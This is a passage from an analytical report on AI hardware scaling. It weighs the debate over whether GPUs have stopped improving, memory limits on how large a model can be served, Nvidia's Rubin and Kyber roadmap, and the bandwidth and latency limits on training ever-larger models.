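Nvidia had planned to join two Rubin packages into a four-die processor called Rubin Ultra, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled that version. SemiAnalysis gave no reason, according to Hardwareluxx (*Probleme beim Packaging*, 2026), which suspects warping. If a package bends by even a few micrometres, some of the dies lose contact with the wiring underneath. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, also mentions manufacturing concerns. If Nvidia and TSMC could not yet make four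 dies work together in a product, ten by 2028 is an ambitious target. Chipmakers are working on glass substrates, which may bend less, so the problem may be temporary.

### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that most of these gains are finished. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources, but the numbers still have to travel from memory, and he thinks the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. Designers could easily put far more arithmetic units on a chip, but these would be what he calls "useless FLOPS" because the memory could not supply them with numbers.

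He then claims that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later progress came from one-off features: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data efficiently, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He writes that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" now that these features have all been added. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to last a little longer, until perhaps 2026 or 2027.

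Finally, Dettmers accepts that larger training runs produce better models, but each equal improvement requires multiplying the computation. While GPUs improved exponentially, developers could get that computation at a roughly steady cost. Without better GPUs, the cost grows exponentially, so he expected scaling to become physically infeasible after one or two more years.

As in 2020, he claims there is a ceiling. He isn't sceptical about the usefulness of AI, and a month later he wrote that agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

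The evidence doesn't fit a 2018 peak well. Dally's timeline shows 16-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia chip from 2016, which also had high-bandwidth memory, and Tensor Cores on one from 2017. Half of the features that Dettmers places after the peak therefore came before it. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, but a whole Rubin does nearly 13 times as much BF16 arithmetic as an A100, so it would have to cost nearly 13 times as much for performance per cost to have stayed the same. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that speed per dollar at a fixed precision was still improving by about 30% a year, though that is slower than the headline speeds suggest.

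Dettmers is partly right about memory. It has fallen behind arithmetic, but by less than the raw speeds suggest. One Rubin die receives about seven times as many bytes per second as an A100, or 28 times as many numbers if each has 4 bits instead of 16. Its arithmetic is 56 times as fast, so a program now has to do twice as many operations with each number it fetches to keep the chip busy.

### Fu's reply

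Dan Fu, an assistant professor at UC San Diego, leads the cloud company Together AI's work on kernels, the small programs that run on GPUs. He replied a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Fu pointed out that leading training runs, such as DeepSeek-V3's, often achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and that running a model often achieves less than 10%. Better software could therefore make AI much faster on existing chips. He also called models a lagging indicator, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs.

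Results from 2026 support him on training. Nvidia reports that its software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 trillion operations per second on each GB300, a later version of Blackwell. Earlier results on the GB200 were 606 trillion. Both chips peak at about 5,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia used that format, utilisation rose from 12% to 33%. Software alone made the GB300 1.5 times as fast in six months.

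But this gain also has a limit. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a one-time fivefold gain, and nobody gets close to 100% in practice. Utilisation is low partly because peak speed has grown faster than everything else. Meta achieved about 40% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower and therefore easier to keep supplied with data. Mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3 also spend more time sending data between chips.

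Fu's figure for running models is weaker evidence. When a model generates its answer one token at a time, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters, as in the GPT-3 example, and Nvidia calls this phase fundamentally limited by memory. Software can help by processing more requests together, but it can't put all the idle arithmetic units to use, so on this point Fu's evidence supports Dettmers.

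### What happened in 2026

Rubin is a counterexample to the claim that GPUs no longer improve. It is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in FP4, which both chips support, so the gain can't come from shorter numbers. According to valley.town's figures, Nvidia achieved it with 1.4 times as many cores, matrix units that do twice as much per clock cycle, and a clock 1.25 times as fast. However, Rubin also uses at least 1.5 times as much power, and in BF16 it is only about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell. Dettmers underestimated how much faster designers could still make 4-bit arithmetic, but his broader point about diminishing returns looks sound.

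His forecast for racks is harder to judge. Nvidia had planned a rack called Kyber, with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, for 2027. SemiAnalysis reported in July that Kyber was delayed to 2028 because its central circuit board was too hard to manufacture, and that Nvidia had also scrapped the fallback design (The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that the company did not address the reported delay. A delay shows that the next step is difficult, but it doesn't rule out further steps.

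Models also kept improving. One sign is that OpenAI's loss figures had dropped by GPT-6.2, though this isn't clean evidence that scaling alone still works. Dettmers's deadline of one or two years also runs until December 2027.

Rubin can't explain much of this progress, because Nvidia didn't plan to start shipping it to the large cloud companies until the autumn of 2026. Developers must have trained most of the year's models on Blackwell or older chips, as one would expect from Fu's argument about lag. The first models trained mainly on Rubin will probably appear in 2027. So even if GPUs had stopped improving in December 2026, developers would still have a 3.5-fold gain in peak speed per processor to use.

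## How large a model can today's memory and chips run?

A faster processor doesn't help run a larger model if the model doesn't fit in memory. By one careful estimate, the best systems in wide use in 2026 can run a model with 20 to 27 trillion parameters at a comfortable speed, which is seven to ten times the size of Kimi K3. Memory severely limited model size in 2024. It limits it less now, and from about 2028 it should matter less than training compute if Nvidia's next racks arrive.

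### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A language model answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory and use it on thousands of tokens. During decode, it writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as similar to training and often limited by arithmetic speed, and decode as limited by memory bandwidth.

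The chip also has to fetch a record of the conversation so far. For each earlier token, every layer of the model stores some intermediate results, known as keys and values, to avoid working them out again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. At two bytes per number, its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

For each token, a model caches keys and values in every layer and every key-value head (heads are parallel parts of the attention step). Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head for each key or value, so at 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 328 kilobytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 43 gigabytes, on top of 140 gigabytes for the parameters. Patel and Singh (2026) calculate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that GPT-3's older design would need 618 gigabytes for a conversation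 of that length, far more than its 350 gigabytes of parameters. Model designers have since shrunk the cache by sharing keys and values between heads or compressing them.

Users whose requests run together share the parameters, but each needs a separate cache. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, explained the consequences in Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture from 2026. Each step of decoding takes at least as long as the slower of these two:

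- Arithmetic: users × active parameters ÷ multiplications per second
- Memory: (bytes of total parameters + users × bytes of cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The second line uses total parameters because different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch of requests needs nearly every expert.

A typical GPU can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit parameter. If we ignore the caches, fetching the parameters and doing the arithmetic therefore take the same time when the number of simultaneous users is about 300 times the model's sparsity, which is the ratio of its total to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, a sparsity of about 18, so it needs about 5,400 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

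Small operators can't find that many users. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) calculate that DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, used 0.6% of the peak speed of a server with eight H100s. At a usable speed, the server produced a million tokens for about $21, compared with $0.26 for a cluster of 96 GPUs with thousands of users. Yuan works for a company and the paper argues for a rival chip, so the comparison may be biased against GPUs, but the pattern matches Pope's formulas.

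However, an operator can't keep adding users, because their caches fill the memory, as *TileLens* (2026) points out. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has about 14 terabytes of HBM. If half of it held caches of 43 gigabytes each, there would be room for only about 160 users. Splitting the memory evenly between parameters and caches is a reasonable compromise. If caches get a smaller share, each fetch of the parameters serves too few users. If they get a larger share, most of the data fetched is cache, and adding users does little to reduce the amount fetched per user.

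### Nesov's estimate, step by step

In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasting, used this compromise to estimate the largest model that each generation of hardware can run. He allowed for the model's layers to be split across several scale-up systems in a chain.

Pope explains why operators would divide a model between scale-up systems by layer. In a mixture of experts, any chip may have to send data to any other at every layer. The links within a system are fast enough for this, but the links between systems are about eight times slower. Operators therefore keep all of a layer's experts in one system and send data to the next system only when the model reaches the layers stored there. Adding systems makes room for more parameters but doesn't make the model faster.

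Suppose that reading a full stack of memory takes a time T, and that a request passes through N systems to produce its next output:

1. All the stacks in a system can be read in parallel, so reading the whole system's memory also takes T.
2. Half of the memory holds parameters. The request has to wait T/2 for these in each system, or NT/2 in all.
3. The other half holds users' caches. At any moment only 1/N of the users are being served in a given system, because the rest are elsewhere in the chain. Reading the active caches takes T/2N in each system, which adds up to T/2 over the chain.
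4. One pass therefore takes NT/2 + T/2, or (N+1)T/2.

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that each pass through the model produces three tokens with speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them together. Each pass can then take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

Each HBM stack in Nvidia's GB200, the first Blackwell rack, holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1 terabyte per second, so T is 24 milliseconds. Two racks take 3 × 24 ÷ 2 = 36 milliseconds, which is just within the budget, but three would take 48, which is too slow. Each rack has 13.8 terabytes of HBM, so half the memory in two racks is also 13.8 terabytes. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that holds 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

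Memory speed matters as much as memory size. The GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of HBM, almost 50% more than the GB200, but each stack takes 36 milliseconds to read. Only one rack therefore fits within the time budget, and the maximum model size falls to 20 trillion parameters. The first Rubin rack also has about 20 terabytes, but its stacks take only 13 milliseconds to read, so operators can chain four racks and run a model with 83 trillion parameters.

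### Estimated sizes by year

Nesov then estimates how large a model developers would want to train. He takes 120 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for a model with 8x sparsity. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, training compute is 720 times the square of the number of active parameters. He assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute for 2026, which gives 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

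Nesov expects a shortage of data from 2027 on. He assumes developers have 200 trillion different tokens and make up for the shortage partly by repeating them and partly by training a larger model than they otherwise would. The results below are in trillions of parameters. Each system appears in the year Nesov expects it to be plentiful, about a year after its release.

| Year | Longest chain of systems | Most that memory allows | Best size for the training compute |
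|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 H100 servers | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 2 H100 servers or 1 H200 server | 1.1 to 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 2025 | 2 GB200 racks | 27 | 7.2 |
| 2026 | 2 GB200 racks or 1 GB300 rack | 20 to 27 | 10 |
| 2027 | 4 Rubin racks | 83 | 30 |
| 2028 | 4 Kyber racks | 442 | 240 |
| 2029 | 3 Feynman systems (first version) | 1,700 | 650 |
| 2030 | 4 Feynman systems (second version) | 2,900 | 790 |
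| 2031 | 4 Feynman systems (second version) | 2,900 | 1,400 |

Feynman is Nvidia's planned successor to Rubin. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, report that Nvidia has announced a Feynman system called NVL1152 that spans several racks. Nesov assumes that it links eight Kyber racks.

Memory was the tightest limit in 2024. Developers had enough compute to justify 4.2 trillion parameters, but Nvidia's servers had only eight GPUs each and could serve less than a third of that at the target speed. This fits the history quite well. GPT-4, released in 2023, was widely rumoured to have more than a trillion parameters, and most leading models do not seem to have been much larger for about two years afterwards. Pope calls the move to larger scale-up systems "a huge unlock". He also says Google has had very large ones for a long time, so Nesov's figures for Nvidia's servers don't apply to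 every developer.

In 2025 and 2026 the models fit, but only because Nesov assumes 8x sparsity for them. Higher sparsity would make better use of the same training compute. He estimates from published experiments that a model with 8x sparsity does as well as an ordinary model trained with three times the compute, and one with 30x sparsity as well as an ordinary model trained with six times. By his method, a 2026 model with 30x sparsity would need about 30 trillion parameters, slightly more than two GB200 racks can hold. A 2027 model with the same sparsity would need 96 trillion, and the maximum that year is 83 trillion. In the table, models from 2028 on have 30x sparsity and still fit, so a developer who wanted a better model would need more training compute rather than more memory.

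None of these figures is a disclosed model size. Li's estimates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are compatible with Nesov's 10 trillion, but their central values, both below 5 trillion, suggest that developers had not built models as large as their hardware could run. Developers may prefer smaller models because they are faster and cheaper, even when a larger one fits. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI is training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters.

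### How much depends on the assumptions?

The figures for what memory allows are sensitive to several choices:

- **Speed:** At 55 tokens per second instead of 80, operators could chain two GB300 racks and the maximum would double to 41 trillion parameters.
- **Tokens per pass:** If speculative decoding gave two tokens per pass instead of three, only one GB200 rack would meet the target, which halves the maximum to about 14 trillion.
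- **Precision:** Parameters with 8 bits would take up twice as much memory, so half as many would fit.
- **Perfect use of bandwidth:** *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth. The models had just 7 to 8 billion parameters, and large ones may do better because fixed delays matter less. But if a GB200 rack reached half of its peak, a single full rack would manage only 62 tokens per second.
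- **No other delays:** Nesov leaves out time spent on arithmetic and on sending data between chips.
- **Experts stay together:** DeepSeek spreads its experts over 144 GPUs in many small servers, and Yuan and Long put the resulting utilisation at 20 to 25%. Nesov doubts that this would work well for much larger models, which have to send more data for each token.

Most of these would lower the maximum, but the last one could raise it. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) accounts for network delays and treats speed and cost per token as a trade-off. This is better than treating the limit as a fixed number, because a model above the limit still runs, only more slowly or at a higher cost.

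The estimates of training compute are more speculative. Nesov assumes that training takes three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, and that one company will devote 3 gigawatts of chips to training its 2028 model, up from 0.3 gigawatts for its 2026 model. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain. The Farseer scaling law implies that the ratio rises with compute, which would make the best models smaller than Nesov expects. However, the experiments behind the law used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute he assumes for 2026.

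### Will the Kyber racks arrive in time?

The figure for 2027 looks safe. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin racks were already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud in November.

The 2028 figure is in doubt because it assumes that Nvidia releases Kyber in 2027 and that the racks are plentiful a year later. SemiAnalysis reported a delay to 2028, which would upset that schedule. Nvidia also scrapped a fallback that would have joined two existing racks. The News International reports that cloud companies objected that it was awkward to install and run. A larger system that links eight racks with optical connections will probably also be late or scarce. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, concludes that Nvidia has no proven way to go beyond its current rack size with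 Rubin Ultra.

*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan said any delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that "our roadmap is on track", but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* quotes no date for Kyber. The SemiAnalysis report is still the most specific public information, and if it is right, Kyber racks won't be plentiful until about 2029.

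Kyber may also have less memory than Nesov assumed. His figure of 110 terabytes per rack implies 16 stacks of memory on each of 144 processors, which matches the four-die Rubin Ultra that Nvidia has reportedly cancelled. If each processor has two dies and eight stacks instead, the rack will have 55 terabytes, and four racks will hold 221 trillion parameters, slightly too few for the 240 trillion in the table.

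A delay would have a limited effect, though. With 8x sparsity, Nesov's method gives about 75 trillion parameters for a 2028 model, which would fit in four of the Rubin racks Nvidia is already shipping. The developer would lose the benefit of going from 8x to 30x sparsity, which is equivalent to doubling its training compute. At the pace Epoch AI estimated, better algorithms would make up for that loss in about eight months.

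### GPT-4.5, a model that may have come too early

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API that July. OpenAI never published the model's size, but Nesov thinks it was probably close to the 7.2 trillion parameters that his table gives for 2025.

If so, it was too big for the hardware of the time, because the GB200 racks that could serve it well were not yet common. Nesov calculates that it would have needed a chain of five servers with eight Blackwell GPUs each. Each pass would have taken 68 milliseconds, limiting output to 44 tokens per second. For the older H100 servers, the same formula gives a chain of 12 and about 23 tokens per second.

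Slow output also makes a model harder to improve. To train a model to reason, developers have it write many long answers and reinforce the successful ones. A slow model completes fewer rounds in the same time, which may help explain why OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5.

This account is plausible but unproven. GPT-4.5 may have been smaller than Nesov supposes, and its high price may partly reflect a general shortage of chips. OpenAI may also have dropped it because smaller reasoning models did better on the tasks customers paid for. OpenAI did train and sell the model, so a model of that size was possible on the hardware, though the hardware made it unattractive.

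### "The Transistor Cliff"

*The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay by Sarah Constantin in the magazine Asterisk, was much more pessimistic about memory's effect on training. Even the best training runs used only about 60% of their chips' peak speed, and Constantin attributed the other 40% to moving data to and from memory. That is about two and a half months of a six-month run.

Arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth had grown only 30-fold. If both trends continued, chips would spend more and more of their time waiting for data. Constantin assumed that developers would let the time spent on memory at most double. She concluded that training compute could then grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and wrote that such a world "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

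The two factors are close to what growth in bandwidth alone would give, because a 30-fold rise in 20 years is a factor of 3.3 in seven years and 18 in seventeen. Letting the memory time double should allow roughly twice as much growth, so the bound was probably too strict even under its own assumptions.

Constantin presented it as one scenario and listed ways to avoid it, including better memory and algorithms that use memory less. If these eased the bottleneck tenfold or more, she thought compute could grow 100-fold to 1,000-fold by 2030.

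OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 15 years ahead of the pessimistic scenario. But OpenAI can call any model GPT-5, so training compute is a better test than the name. Nesov estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷, about 60 times as much, with four years left before 2030.

The bound failed mainly because each new chip comes with its own memory, so doubling the number of chips doubles the total memory bandwidth as well as the arithmetic speed. Constantin considered whether a developer could buy more chips, but answered that training would take too long. The actual limit on adding chips is the movement of data between them, which is a separate problem.

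Training also uses each byte it reads from memory in many operations, because it multiplies large blocks of numbers, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains. A training step can cover millions of tokens, so a chip can apply each parameter to thousands of them, far more than the 300 or so it needs to stay busy. Memory did not cause all of the missing 40%, since chips also wait for each other.

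Memory bandwidth has grown faster on AI chips than the trend for ordinary DRAM. A Rubin processor has about 14 times the bandwidth of an A100 from six years earlier, while Constantin's trend would have given 2.8 times. She also doubted that engineers could stack more than 12 layers of memory without heat becoming a problem, but Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 16 for the two latest generations of HBM. Her argument would have worked better for decode, where bandwidth is the main limit.

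Another forecast from 2023 has held up better. In *The AI Brick Wall*, Patel (2023) put the practical limit for models that use all their parameters on every token at between 1 and 10 trillion parameters because of training costs. Training a model with a trillion parameters on A100s would cost about $300 million. A model ten times larger would also need ten times as much data, raising the cost 100-fold to $30 billion. Patel expected new hardware and designs to allow larger models, and developers have since built them using mixtures of experts. Nesov's estimate of 1.3 trillion *active* parameters for 2026 is still near the bottom of Patel's range.

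### DRAM is improving slowly, and there isn't enough of it

DRAM scaling has slowed, as SRAM scaling has. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014 will take more than ten years. The doubling time has therefore risen from 1.5 to 3 years to more than 5.

HBM has done better because manufacturers also stack more dies and add more connections. Between 2013 and 2026, a stack's maximum capacity rose from 4 to 64 gigabytes and its bandwidth from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes per second. Both are 16-fold increases, so a full stack of either generation takes about a thirtieth of a second to read, which is why T has stayed in the tens of milliseconds. Most of the growth in Nesov's maximum therefore comes from putting more stacks in each system, which costs money but doesn't require denser memory.

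HBM cost 35% more per gigabyte in 2025 than in 2023, according to Ma and Patterson, because taller stacks of denser dies are harder to make. Ordinary DRAM became much cheaper over roughly the same period, but demand from AI pushed up all memory prices in 2026.

The HBM shortage began in 2025 and is expected to last until at least the end of 2027, according to an International Energy Agency analysis cited by Patel and Singh. Buyers are trying to secure supplies years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that most of the increase was for memory. The shortage has also spread to ordinary computers. Yuan and Long write that Apple withdrew the Mac Studio versions with 128 gigabytes of memory or more, which people had bought to run large models at home.

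A shortage limits how many racks manufacturers can build, but not how much memory each one has. A company that can afford the racks can still run a very large model, though for fewer users. New factories should eventually end the shortage, but they can't make DRAM cells any smaller.

One possible way past the slowdown is 3D DRAM. HBM is a stack of finished dies, each with a single layer of memory cells. In 3D DRAM, manufacturers would build many layers of cells within one die, as they already do for the flash memory that stores files in phones. DRAM is harder to build this way because each cell needs a capacitor big enough to hold its charge. Laying the capacitors on their sides makes stacking possible but takes up more area, so a die needs many layers before it stores more per unit of area than an ordinary one. Memory makers have mostly talked about production around 2030 or later, so 3D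 DRAM is unlikely to affect the models of the next few years, but it could restart growth in the 2030s.

High-bandwidth flash may arrive sooner. Ma and Patterson compare a planned 512-gigabyte flash stack with a 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack that has the same bandwidth. Flash wears out if a chip writes to it too often, so it suits parameters, which don't change while a model runs, better than users' caches. But by Nesov's reasoning, ten times the capacity at the same bandwidth doesn't allow a model ten times as large. Reading the whole flash stack would take 313 milliseconds, and a chip could read only 61 gigabytes in 37.5 milliseconds. The extra capacity would mainly help with models so sparse that each step uses only a small part of them, or with work where users can wait.

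Some designers aim for bandwidth instead. Chipmakers can put processors underneath or on top of the memory, which shortens the wires between them and makes room for many more wires. Ma and Patterson warn that such a stack is hard to cool, but decode needs little arithmetic, so designers could run the processors slowly to limit heat. Groq and Cerebras went further and built chips that kept the whole model in SRAM. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 would fill about 1,700 of Groq's chips or nine of Cerebras's wafers. Both companies later had to add DRAM.

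## Can building more chips make up for slower progress in each chip?

If AI chips stopped improving after Rubin, developers could still make their training runs much larger into the early 2030s by using more chips. More chips already account for between a third and a half of the growth in training compute. But without better chips, spending and electricity use would have to grow faster, and developers would probably run short of money long before a cluster reached its physical size limit.

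### Where the growth in training compute came from

Training compute is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

| Model | Chips | Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100s | 125 | 20% | 15 | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s | 312 | 40% | 90 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
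| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,000 H100s | 1,000 | 40% | 72 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Largest models of 2026 | 200,000 H100s | 2,000 (8-bit) | 40% | 90 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by David Patterson and colleagues (2021), gives the figures for GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI gives the number of chips and days for Llama. GPT-4's number of chips is a rumour, and Nesov assumed its utilisation and training time. The last row is Nesov's estimate.

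Training compute grew about 4,000-fold from GPT-3 to the largest models of 2026. Developers used 20 times as many chips, each 16 times as fast, for six times as long and at twice the utilisation. Since GPT-4, more of the growth has come from adding chips than from making each chip faster. The number of chips rose about ninefold, while speed per chip rose about sixfold, including a twofold gain from switching to 8-bit numbers.

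Broader data show a similar pattern. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both rose about 1.6-fold a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown of training runs since 2018, which found that each year developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and got 1.4 times the speed from each.

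Developers can't keep making runs longer. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (Epoch AI, 2024) explains that they rarely train for more than six months because the hardware and methods go out of date. Utilisation can't rise much above 40% either. If chips also stopped getting faster, the number of chips in a run would have to grow 3.6-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, to sustain the growth in training compute in Epoch's breakdown.

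### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but this change is not statistically significant, and the period Epoch studied ended before Nvidia recorded any sales of Rubin chips. Epoch's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 measures total capacity rather than new sales, and includes the 2023 surge.

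Most of the current growth in computing power comes from higher spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Heffernan cites another Epoch estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives 2.5, the yearly growth factor that Epoch found in chip sales. If performance per dollar stopped improving and spending kept growing at 70%, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 16 months instead of every nine.

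Google's TPU chips are a recent example of computing power growing mainly because more chips were shipped. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second (Epoch AI's *Josh You*, a page listing that researcher's work). The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful as in the second quarter.

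Data centres are growing quickly too. In November 2026 the largest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts. The ranking is uncertain, because Epoch expects one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

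Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, that many H100s could do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, five times Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. In practice, several companies share the site and use part of it to run finished models.

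Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Bigger sites therefore account for about 70% of the growth in computing capacity, and more efficient chips account for the rest.

### Why larger clusters are harder to keep busy

Dettmers argued in 2020 that beyond a certain size, adding chips would make a cluster slower. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph worked out where such limits lie, and Epoch AI published a summary in 2024.

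During training, the program updates the parameters after each batch of text. Engineers can divide this work between chips in four ways:

- **By data:** Each group of chips has a copy of the model and reads part of the batch. Before every update, the groups have to combine their proposed changes to the parameters.
- **By layer:** Each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip with the next layers.
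- **By slicing the layers:** Several chips share each matrix multiplication. They have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications, so they need very fast links.
- **By expert:** In a mixture of experts, different chips hold different experts and send tokens to each other in every layer.

Engineers combine these methods because communication grows with the number of ways each method divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of those numbers. For example, the developers of the Falcon-180B model divided the data 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and each matrix 8 ways, which let them use 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

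But with a larger model, each chip does less work between exchanges. Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger and, following the 2022 scaling law, trains it on ten times as much text. Training then takes 100 times as much arithmetic, so finishing in the same three months requires 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, each update takes only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work per update, in a tenth of the time.

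Small pieces of work also require more memory traffic per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² reads and writes. Halving d therefore cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. Once the pieces are small enough, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

Epoch AI estimates that in a three-month training run, utilisation starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with about 15 trillion parameters that uses all of them for every token. A developer could go further, but would need extra chips to make up for the time each one spends idle. Faster arithmetic doesn't raise this limit by itself. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the A100 because the H100's memory and network speeds improved less than its arithmetic speed.

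### The point where more chips stop helping

A further limit comes from latency, the minimum delay before one chip's message reaches another. Unlike a shortage of bandwidth, buying more chips can't reduce it. Epoch's simplest calculation goes like this:

1. A model has 120 layers, with two matrix multiplications in each. The chips go through the layers forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the changes, so they exchange results at least 4 × 120 = 480 times per update.
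2. Each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, so an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
3. Three months is long enough for about 1.8 billion such updates.
4. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can read about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters.

In general, the largest possible number of parameters is:

N = training time × batch size ÷ (80 × number of layers × delay per exchange)

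Training that model would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Epoch calls this limit the latency wall, because a developer could not train a larger model in three months with any number of chips without changing the method. Latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of AI hardware since 2017.

Dettmers was therefore right that such a limit exists, but it is further away than he thought. His most generous ceiling was 10,000 times the systems of 2020. The limit on efficient training is about 64,000 times the training compute of GPT-3, the largest language model when he wrote, and the wall is more than 60 million times GPT-3's training compute.

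The speed of light would barely limit training even across chips on opposite sides of the United States. In its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI considered data centres joined by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. If they shared only parameter updates, each exchange would take 110 milliseconds, allowing about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, the rumoured size for GPT-4, the delay would permit a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter constraint, but operators could add more fibre.

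### How larger batches would move these limits

In the formula for the latency wall, a batch ten times larger allows a model ten times larger. A larger batch also gives each chip more work between exchanges, which keeps utilisation high for longer.

But increasing the batch size eventually stops helping. A batch is a sample of text used to estimate which changes would help the model on all text. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate, so the model needs fewer updates. Beyond the "critical batch size", the estimate is already accurate enough that adding more text mostly wastes computation.

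Fortunately, the critical batch size grows during training and with the amount of data. Epoch's main estimate assumes that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) found faster growth:

critical batch size = 17.75 × (training tokens)^0.47

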